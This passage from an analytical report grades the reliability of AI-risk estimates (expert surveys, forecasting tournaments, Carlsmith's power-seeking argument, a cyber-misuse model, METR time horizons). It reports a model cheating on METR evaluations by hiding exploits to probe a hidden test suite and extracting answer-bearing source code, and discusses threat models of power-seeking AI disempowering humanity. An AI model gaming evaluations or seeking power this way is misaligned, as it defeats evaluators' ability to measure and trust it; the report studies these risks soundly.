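Hubinger's estimate of over 10% is a much stronger claim than LEAP's 10%, although the numbers are similar. His is the probability that everyone dies within about ten years, and it does not assume rapid progress. An AI catastrophe as the LEAP panel defines it could leave nine tenths of humanity alive.

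Extinction would require a further step beyond mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people are spread across the globe and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that destroyed the world's institutions would need some additional mechanism to kill the survivors. The tournament's forecasters evidently thought something similar, because their median probabilities for extinction were between a sixth and a third of those for catastrophe.

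Disempowerment also differs because it need not involve many deaths. AI Impacts included it to cover scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity even though some people survive. It acknowledges that this makes it unclear how much of the stated probability refers to literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the fraction is low. Shortening the survey result to "a 10% risk of extinction" therefore changes the event and probably overstates its probability.

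Conditions also make estimates hard to compare. Williams's 70% is conditional on governments not regulating AI and companies not slowing down together. A minister can't compare it with an unconditional 10% without estimating how likely those conditions are, which may depend partly on what she does.

### Three meanings of spread

The 2023 survey's mean answer was 16.2%, with a standard deviation of 23 points across 1,321 responses. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of responses gives a standard error of about 0.6 points. This measures how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion of people like its respondents. Ten thousand more responses would shrink the standard error further without adding any knowledge about AI.

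The spread between respondents is far wider. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the same answers run from 0% to 70%. If the researchers are guessing at one quantity, most of them must be far from it. The spread entry of a risk estimate should state this range in full, because a percentage or "a factor of" can't describe an interval that starts at zero.

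Neither figure shows how sure any one respondent was of their estimate. A researcher who answers 5% after years of study and one who answers 5% because it was the first small number that came to mind contribute the same data point. The probability expresses their doubt about whether the event will happen, but not how easily a good argument would move them to 1% or 30%.

Kauk's experiment with language models shows that respondents can agree more closely while being individually less confident. He put the survey's general question to 241 models and asked each for a 90% interval around its answer. The standard deviation of the answers was 3.4 points among models released since March 2026 and 5.5 among older ones, but newer models tended to give higher upper bounds. A reader who saw only the narrower spread between models would think the newer ones were more certain.

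He also asked each model the question five times. Only about half of the variation among single answers came from stable differences between models and their settings, and the rest came from differences between runs of the same model. The surveys of researchers collect one answer per person per question, so they can't show how much someone's answer would change if they were asked again a week later.

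### Scoring the three figures

On the proxy criterion, the tournament scores 3–4 because it asked about extinction by 2100. The 3 applies if forecasts made a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT are now thought to answer a rather different question. The survey scores 1–2 because it merges extinction with disempowerment and its general question has no deadline. LEAP also scores 1–2. Extinction within five years would count as a catastrophe under its definition, so its 10% can serve as an upper bound on the probability of extinction in that period, but only under rapid progress.

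**Empirical basis.** Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe on this scale, so no figure can score above 1, the level for educated guesses. Grace and colleagues call their respondents' forecasts "educated guesses". The tournament and LEAP score 1 because participants could at least draw on one another's evidence or write out their reasons.

The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts uses this finding to defend the survey, and it is good evidence that worried researchers did not drive the result by replying more often. But it also means the answer may owe little to knowledge of the risk, which is why the survey scores 0–1.

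**Method.** The survey is careful polling, but it scores 1–2 as a way of estimating the chance of an unprecedented event, because respondents worked alone and the answers to its two main wordings came out in an impossible order. The tournament and LEAP score 2, which means an acceptable method with limited consensus on its reliability. Structured forecasting has a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but no comparable record on questions about 2100. Organisers can also reward forecasters for accuracy on next year's events, but 2100 is too far away for them to do the same.

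**Validation.** The survey scores 0. Later rounds show whether researchers still hold the same opinion, and nobody can compare that opinion with an outcome.

The tournament's forecasts have been checked against outcomes once, using the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Those questions covered subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks (Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists them). *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall.

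The institute wanted to learn whether short-term accuracy goes with particular long-term estimates. It did not for the two groups, which did equally well on the resolved questions but gave probabilities of extinction from AI that differed about tenfold. Their record therefore gives no reason to prefer either figure. A correlation among individual forecasters would show what good short-term forecasters believe about 2100. It would validate their estimates only if their skill carried over from events three years away to one 78 years away, and from benchmarks to human extinction.

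The field guide reports that both groups greatly underestimated near-term AI progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then happened. This might be a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, since LEAP's experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe more likely, but a forecaster can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that people will keep it under control. The tournament therefore scores 0–1, where 1 means a weak and very indirect check.

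LEAP also scores 0–1 because its long-range forecasts are as hard to check as the tournament's, though some of its other questions will resolve sooner. The median expert gives a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. If such an event happens at all, both groups give a 25% chance that it happens by 2031.

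**Theoretical understanding.** All three score 1, for preliminary theory. Detailed arguments describe how AI could escape control, but there is no accepted account of how likely each step is. LEAP's forecasters disagreed, for example, about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a large one. The field guide attributes the tournament's stalemate to a similar disagreement, over whether to start from what is unusual about AI or from how often past technologies have caused catastrophes. Expertise in building AI may not help much here. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

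Each row below is a NUSAP expression, with the grade in the assessment entry as in the 1992 paper.

| Source | Numeral | Unit | Spread | Assessment | Pedigree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2023 | 5 | % chance that AI ever causes extinction or lasting disempowerment; median AI researcher | 0 to 70 (middle 90% of answers) | [0.15–0.30] | {1–2, 0–1, 1–2, 0, 1} |
| Survey, 2024 | 10 | The same | A quarter of answers at 25 or more | [0.15–0.30] | {1–2, 0–1, 1–2, 0, 1} |
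| Tournament, AI experts | A few | % chance that AI causes extinction by 2100; median forecaster | Factor of 10 between the groups | [0.35–0.45] | {3–4, 1, 2, 0–1, 1} |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 0.4 | The same | Factor of 10 between the groups | [0.35–0.45] | {3–4, 1, 2, 0–1, 1} |
| LEAP, 2026 | 10 | % chance that AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if progress is rapid; median expert | Factor of 5 between scenarios | [0.25–0.35] | {1–2, 1, 2, 0–1, 1} |

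The groups differ by a factor of ten, so a more exact number than "a few" would add nothing. The spread entries do not all measure the same thing. The factor of 5 for LEAP compares answers to two different questions, and a complete entry would also need the range of answers to each.

The tournament gets the best grade mainly because the imaginary ministry asked about extinction. If it had asked about extinction or lasting disempowerment, with no deadline, the survey's proxy score would rise to 3 and the tournament's would fall to 2. The survey's grade would then be 0.25–0.35 and the tournament's 0.30–0.35, a negligible difference.

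For comparison, the 2023 survey does well as a measure of opinion. It scores 3 for proxy, because it measured researchers' opinions directly but only 15% took part, and 4 for empirical basis, because it is a large sample of direct measurements. Method scores 3 because it is reliable and common in an established discipline. Validation scores 2 because other rounds gave similar results but were run by the same team, so the comparison isn't independent. Theoretical understanding scores 1 because nobody has explained the wording effects. The total is 13 out of 20, or 0.65, for the same number from the same respondents.

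### Are similar medians independent evidence?

The 2024 survey, LEAP's rapid scenario and the language models all have a median of 10%, and the tournament's AI experts are close, at 12%. The 1992 corroboration rule allows agreement between independent procedures to raise a grade by up to half, so a grade of 0.30 could become 0.45.

With answers this scattered, the rule's test of agreement is easy to pass. If the tournament's answers varied about as widely as the survey's, its two groups' estimates of 12% and 2% would count as close enough for the full bonus, even though neither group persuaded the other in four months.

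The bonus therefore depends on whether the procedures are independent and measure the same thing. The survey asked about extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, while LEAP asked about mass death by 2100 assuming rapid AI progress, so their matching 10% estimates are partly a coincidence.

Independence is also doubtful, because the survey and LEAP both draw on people who work in AI and read the same papers and news. AI Impacts links to its past surveys in the invitation, although it says the linked pages don't feature extinction risk prominently. Any respondent who has seen a headline about earlier results knows what a normal answer looks like, and a number near it will feel reasonable.

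The language models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human one. Kauk argues that these answers are not independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the companies' training choices. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, polls, experts or forecasters. He leaves open whether newer models have begun to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but says that his data would also fit a growing overlap in training material. Until someone can determine which explanation is right, the 241 answers deserve no more weight than the human estimates behind them.

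The tournament's two groups are closer to independent procedures. They had different forecasting habits but estimated the probability of the same event by the same deadline, and their final extinction estimates differed by about a factor of ten.

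## Grading catastrophe probabilities built from a chain of premises

A survey answer doesn't show how the respondent reached it. Some researchers instead write out the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, uses this method to estimate how likely it is that humans permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070.

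His argument concerns strategic agents, the term used here for AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

| Short name | Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
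| Timelines | Building strategic agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Agents that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed agents seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
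| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the probabilities is correct. Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and says he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit every premise. In a May 2022 note, he raised the total to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about.

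### A spread that a percentage cannot express

Suppose each premise could be wrong by 30% of its value in either direction. Under the 1992 rule, percentage spreads add when numbers are multiplied, so the product would have a spread of ±180%. That would put the chance of catastrophe between −4% and 14%, but a probability can't be negative.

Calculating the extremes directly avoids this. If every premise is 30% lower, the product is 0.6%. If every premise is 30% higher, capped at 100%, the product is 19%. The low end is about a ninth of Carlsmith's figure and the high end is nearly four times it, so the spread has to be stated as a multiplicative factor.

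Adding the squares of the spreads and taking the square root of the sum would give ±73%, or about 1.4% to 9%. That range is possible, but it assumes the errors are independent. They may not be, because one person supplied all six numbers, and someone who overrates the difficulty of aligning AI may well overrate the difficulty of correcting it later.

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, but when he tried low and high values for each premise, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

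### Scoring the premises

Each premise can be scored on the five criteria, using the same convention as for the surveys. The scores are again illustrations, for a reader asking Carlsmith's own question about disempowerment by 2070.

| Premise | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Theoretical understanding | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 2–3 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 0.30–0.45 |
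| Incentives | 2–3 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 1 | 0.30–0.40 |
| Alignment difficulty | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0–1 | 1 | 0.25–0.30 |
| High-impact failures | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Disempowerment | 2 | 0–1 | 1 | 0 | 0–1 | 0.15–0.25 |

The **proxy** score depends on how precisely a premise's wording defines the thing to estimate. The premise on high-impact failures scores highest because it sets a threshold in dollars. Timelines gets 2–3 because the definition of a strategic agent is detailed but ambiguous. One forecaster who later reviewed the argument gave different probabilities for two readings of "strategic awareness". Incentives gets the same score because Carlsmith uses the word in an unusual sense. He would say people have an incentive to build flammable tables if those are the only tables they can build, even though buyers would prefer fireproof ones. Alignment difficulty gets 2 because "much harder"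 has no threshold, and disempowerment gets 2 because nobody could confirm by 2070 that it was permanent.

**Empirical basis.** For timelines, Carlsmith drew on Open Philanthropy's investigations of AI progress and on expert and personal opinion, which is somewhere between derived data and educated guesses. The estimates for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures rest on argument and analogy, such as the world's poor coordination on climate change. The disempowerment estimate has even less support. Carlsmith settles on 40% after noting that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that a world with such failures might still recover control.

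The method is preliminary and of unknown reliability, since one author assigned probabilities to loosely worded claims and describes the results as unstable. The timelines premise may deserve a 2 for method because other researchers had already tried to model timelines.

**Validation.** Researchers can check forecasts of AI progress a year or two ahead, but the results are a weak guide to the accuracy of forecasts for 2070. Companies now sell AI agents, so part of the premise on incentives has held up, though for weaker systems than Carlsmith had in mind. Testing today's models for signs of power-seeking is at best an indirect check on alignment difficulty. The other two premises describe events with no precedent.

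**Theoretical understanding.** The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of it mathematically, but Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to such theorems, so the theory is still preliminary. The timelines premise lacks an accepted theory of what it would take to build a strategic agent. On the incentives premise, Carlsmith distrusts his own intuition that a task must require planning. The disempowerment premise gets 0–1 because there is hardly any theory of how societies would respond to power-seeking AI.

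The table omits the last premise. Whether a future run by AI systems would be a catastrophe is mostly a question about values, and Carlsmith says he hadn't thought about it much. Scoring it 0 for empirical basis and validation would wrongly suggest that the problem is missing data. The Dutch matrix for assumptions suits it better, because it includes a score for how many peers would have made the same choice. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers would have, but a panel of forecasters put the premise at 40%. Using the panel's figure would lower the total from 5.1% to 2.2%.

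Under the weak-link rule, which gives a product the lowest grade among its factors, the total gets 0.15–0.25 from the disempowerment premise. Applying the rule to each criterion separately makes no difference here, because that premise scores lowest, or ties for lowest, in every column. The full expression is:

5 : % chance that power-seeking AI permanently and catastrophically disempowers humanity by 2070 : 1 to 40 : [0.15–0.25] : {2, 0–1, 1, 0, 0–1}

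This grade is no better than the 2023 survey's, 0.15–0.30, although Carlsmith gives his reasons at length and the survey's respondents gave only a number. Anyone who answers 5% must have some view, perhaps an unconscious one, about whether humanity could recover from a large AI failure. Carlsmith wrote his down, so a scorer can mark it as weak. A matrix that gives no credit for stated reasoning will tend to favour estimates that come with less of it, so the two grades are not really comparable.

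The ministry in the earlier example wanted to know the chance of human extinction by 2100. To estimate that, the argument would need one more premise, and Carlsmith gives no probability for it.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Carlsmith published them in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which now covers twelve reviewers and a panel of forecasters. The reviewers' totals range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk).

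These numbers can be used to draw a diagnostic diagram for the argument. Influence is each premise's share of the disagreement. The table uses the eight reviewers who gave all six probabilities, leaving out Thorstad. The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities, which turn multiplication into addition, so the shares add up to 100%.

| Premise | Lowest and highest | Share of the disagreement | Grade |
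|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 20% to 95% | 25% | 0.15–0.25 |
| Alignment difficulty | 15% to 80% | 25% | 0.25–0.30 |
| Timelines | 25% to 90% | 20% | 0.30–0.45 |
| High-impact failures | 10% to 90% | 17% | 0.30 |
| Catastrophe | 50% to 98% | 11% | Not graded |
| Incentives | 50% to 90% | 2% | 0.30–0.40 |

Disempowerment and alignment difficulty are in the danger zone because they have the lowest grades and together account for half of the disagreement. Including Thorstad, who gave 0.5% for disempowerment and 0.1% for alignment difficulty, raises their share to more than four fifths. The incentives premise hardly contributes to the disagreement, so a better estimate of it would settle very little.

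Eight people are a small sample, and Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask. But superforecasters also disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about disempowerment. His *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the results of a project in which the company Good Judgment asked them about the argument.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
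|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and substituting their figures for his on those three would double his total. They gave the rest much lower probabilities, and their figure for disempowerment is an eighth of his.

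The reviewers' comments suggest what they disagree about. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave disempowerment 20%, thinks people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI capabilities jump suddenly or many systems jointly deceive their makers for a long time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave it 95%, sees many ways the world might get no useful warning, and he doubts that it would respond well to one. Both positions are coherent, and most of the evidence that would decide between them doesn't exist yet. A grade of 0.15–0.25 is meant to convey this, and the superforecasters' 5% estimate deserves no higher grade.

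Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. He says their written arguments did not persuade him much and their record on long-range questions is less proven. He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own view, because their agreement would have made him more confident.

### Does multiplying many premises understate the risk?

Several reviewers objected to the argument's structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had called this problem the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith discusses three versions of it.

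The most obvious problem with multiplying the probabilities of several premises is that people are reluctant to say 95% or 99%, so each extra premise gives them another chance to be too cautious. If the right probability for each of six premises were 95%, the product would be about 74%. Someone who says 85% each time gets about 38%.

Forecasters may also fail to update properly on the earlier premises. They should estimate the probability of disempowerment for a world in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world failed to prevent the damage, so they are presumably bad at handling AI. A forecaster who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low a number.

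The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and calls the product of his premises' probabilities a lower bound, though he would be much less worried if one of the premises were false.

He replies to the objection that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen. People do overlook this, as the impossible order of the answers in the 2023 survey showed. He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this proves little, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

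Carlsmith also restated the premises so that each said things would go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. This doesn't answer Soares's main complaint. In Carlsmith's version, humanity is safe if any one premise fails, whereas Soares thinks survival requires many things to go right. If six things had to go right and each had a 90% chance, humanity would have a 53% chance of surviving and a 47% chance of catastrophe. Reluctance to give probabilities near 100% makes Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe too low, but it would make this one too high, so the direction of the bias depends on which outcome the author breaks into steps.

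There is some evidence on how far the product of the premise probabilities can fall below a direct overall estimate. Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, wrote in the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that his six probabilities implied 0.4%, when he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent", about five times as much. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but they put the chance of all six premises being true at 1%, also five times as much. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, and his overall estimate was 65%.

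The superforecasters' gap may not be all bias, because multiplying medians isn't the same as taking the median of the products. For the nine reviewers who gave all six numbers, including Thorstad, the medians multiply to 9.6%, while the median of their individual totals is 3.5%. Multiplying medians gives too high a figure here, but it can also give one that is too low. Garfinkel's case avoids this problem because both numbers are his, but he is only one person.

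A direct estimate isn't automatically better than one built from premises, so it makes sense to ask for both, as Good Judgment did, and to publish the gap. NUSAP's assessment entry can hold this gap as a suspected systematic error beside the grade. For Carlsmith's figure, the entry might read "possibly low, by up to a factor of 5". His own revision was smaller, doubling his original estimate to 10%.

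### How many weak premises?

Critics say that multiplying the probabilities of the premises makes long arguments look too improbable. The weak-link rule can make them look too well founded, because it ignores how many links are weak. All five graded premises in Carlsmith's argument are weak, but the total would get the same grade if only the disempowerment premise were weak.

An advantage of the rule is that the lowest grade stays the same when an author merges two premises into one or splits one into three. Carlsmith's three-premise version has the same grade as the original, since its last premise includes disempowerment. If grades were multiplied like probabilities, an author could improve an argument's grade by writing fewer premises. That would reward vagueness, and the total would have the same sensitivity to the number of stages that the critics complain about.

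It would be better to keep grading the total by its weakest premise, and to print each premise's grade next to the total. In Carlsmith's argument, excellent evidence about disempowerment would raise the total's grade only to 0.25–0.30, because alignment difficulty is the next weakest premise. A funder who saw only the total might expect one good research project to fix its low grade.

### A risk model with measured inputs

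Estimates of misuse can draw on more data, because criminals have been attacking computers for decades. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyber attack, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. The lead author and seven of the other nineteen work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Each model multiplies four factors:

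expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers first estimate each factor assuming AI gives attackers no real help. They then estimate how the factors change once attackers have an AI system that can solve tasks of a given difficulty on the Cybench or BountyBench benchmark. The change in risk is called uplift.

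Their model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies shows how much of the estimate rests on data. Ransomware gangs rent their software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks. One large gang had 193 affiliates at its peak, so the researchers assume 150 for each of the three biggest gangs and 50 for each of five others, or 700 affiliates in total. They assume that about 200 of these are skilled groups of ten people. They also assume that 40% of the groups attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of those break in through a software vulnerability. That leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

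This counts as data, but it is also several guesses multiplied together. The published sources disagreed about how many gangs both steal and encrypt, so the researchers chose the 40% figure because it was the easiest to use.

Attempts per group were harder to estimate because criminals don't report their failed attempts. One widely quoted statistic would imply that each criminal makes 160,000 attempts a year, so it presumably counts automated scans or emails. The researchers estimated 150 attempts from staffing, 350 from known numbers of victims and 400 from how often a group needs to be paid to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

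The estimated effect of AI comes entirely from elicitation. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine gave estimates for the ransomware model, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five invented experts. One human expert checked those answers for implausible values.

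| Input | Source | Pedigree | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups, without AI | Published counts and assumed shares | {2, 2, 2, 1, 2} | 0.45 |
| Attempts per group, without AI | Staffing estimates and victim counts | {2, 1–2, 1, 1, 2} | 0.35–0.40 |
| Effect of AI, ransomware model | Nine human experts | {1–2, 1, 2, 0–1, 1} | 0.25–0.35 |
| Effect of AI, other models | Simulated experts | {1–2, 1, 1, 0–1, 1} | 0.20–0.30 |

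The two inputs without AI get 2 for proxy because the published counts describe affiliates or victims, which are related to the quantities needed but not the same. The number of groups gets 2 for empirical basis because it comes from indirect counts, and attempts get 1–2 because they also rely on rules of thumb about staffing. The method scores are 2 and 1 because working down from published counts is acceptable, but choosing 200 from three conflicting estimates is a judgment call. Both inputs get 1 for validation because an expert's review of the finished model is not an independent measurement, and he may have anchored on the numbers he was shown. Both get 2 for theory because the criminals' business model is partly understood.

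The estimated effect of AI gets 1–2 for proxy because neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), which several of the attacks depend on. It gets 1 for empirical basis because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no data connect a benchmark score to real attacks. For method, the human procedure gets 2 because it is a recognised form of elicitation, and the simulated one gets 1 because it is experimental. Validation gets 0–1 because the researchers had no measured effects to compare the estimates with. They checked the simulated answers by having one expert review them and, for the ransomware model, by comparing them with the human group's estimates. The theory criterion gets 1 because there is no accepted theory of how AI changes attackers' behaviour.

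In that comparison, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes 70% lower. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. Agreement on one kind of input is therefore weak evidence that the final figures will agree.

The ranges given by the simulated experts also distorted some results. In two of the nine models, the estimated risk is lower with current AI than without any. Murray and colleagues partly blame the simulated experts for answering with narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the skewed ones they had been given. For a quantity given as a range, the model computes the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the number of groups runs from 1 to 40 with 10 most likely, the mean is 13.5.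 If an expert narrows the range to 5 to 15 and keeps 10 as the most likely value, the mean falls to 10, and the estimated risk drops by about a quarter. Someone who sees only the final dollar figure can't detect this, but in NUSAP the change would show up in the spread.

The overall grade under the weak-link rule is 0.25–0.35 for the ransomware model and 0.20–0.30 for the others, not far above Carlsmith's 0.15–0.25. Starting from crime statistics helps only a little, because the part of the answer that concerns AI is still an educated guess. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

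The main advantage of the ransomware model is that parts of it can be checked against data, whereas Carlsmith's total cannot. In the model, an attack has to get through eleven steps, two of which almost always succeed, and its overall chance of success is about 10%. The same paper quotes a statistic that 90% of attacks fail or cause no financial loss. The two figures roughly match, and the comparison would have revealed a model estimate that was far too low. At a 10% success rate, ten groups making 200 attempts each per year would succeed about 200 times, a number that investigators could compare with known victims.

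The benchmarks also need checking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low, although forecasts for the other benchmarks were fairly accurate. Such errors affect the model less than they would a single stated probability, because its estimates are tied to capability levels, not dates. When a new AI system scores higher, an analyst can look up the estimate for the next level without consulting the experts again. But the results labelled "state of the art" describe AI in October 2025.

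This approach fails for attacks that nobody has tried. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers sabotaging the control systems of a uranium plant. Without AI, there are no such attackers and no attempts, so applying any multiplier still gives zero. Someone would have to make up absolute numbers, as Carlsmith had to for AI systems that seek power.

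## Grading AI timeline figures

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability have an advantage over catastrophe probabilities because some of their inputs are measurements. The best known are the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Some forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to the point where AI could replace programmers, while others ask people for a date. The scores below are again illustrations, and each is relative to the milestone that the figure's makers chose.

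### What a time horizon measures

METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the human time and defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is calculated the same way and is shorter.

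A model's time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, based on how long they take people. The model usually finishes them several times faster. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

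In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. The estimate therefore depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

### When the model cheats

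The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, depends on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite, and on another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same test software.

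| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, while the interval around the standard estimate spans a factor of 8. Someone who saw just "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would not know that the choice of scoring rule affects the estimate more than sampling error does. The standard rule probably understates Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. In a NUSAP expression, the spread between scoring rules belongs in the assessment entry, alongside other systematic errors.

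### How fast horizons grow

The growth rate depends on which models go into the calculation. METR (2026) published an updated suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026 and calculated doubling times over several periods. The last column of the table below shows when a horizon of 16 hours at the end of March 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, after about seven doublings.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Horizon of one working year |
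|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | December 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2028 |
| 2019 | 196 days | December 2029 |

The choice of period alone moves the date by two years. METR also calculated these doubling times before March 2026, when it corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. Changing the task suite raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 137 minutes to 214.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor doesn't affect the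 doubling time, because it cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. It would not cancel if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that the reanalysis could not test.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reports that tasks taking people longer are generally harder for AI, but that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for a model to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch covers nearly four doublings, so any trend that includes models crossing it may make later doublings look easier than they are.

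As a measure of success on self-contained technical tasks, the Mythos figure scores 3 for **proxy**, since METR tests models on such tasks directly but the people it times lack the background an employee would have. **Empirical basis** gets 2–3 because the data are direct measurements but few are near the estimated value. GPT-5's horizon, well inside the suite's range, could score a 4. **Method** gets 2–3, because the procedure is the best known in a young field but statisticians are proposing changes. **Validation** gets 1–2 because the reanalyses reuse METR's data, and **theoretical understanding** gets 1–2 because nobody has explained why human time should track difficulty for AI, or why it stops doing so in one stretch. The full expression is:

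≥16 : hours of skilled-human time, 50% success on METR's suite, Claude Mythos Preview : 8.5 to 55 : [0.45–0.65], unreliable above 16 : {3, 2–3, 2–3, 1–2, 1–2}

METR has since changed its approach. In September, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a tight budget. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader set of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new plot includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. The new tasks ease the shortage of long ones, but METR has to estimate how long the longest would take people, which weakens the empirical basis in another way.

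### From horizons to an automated coder

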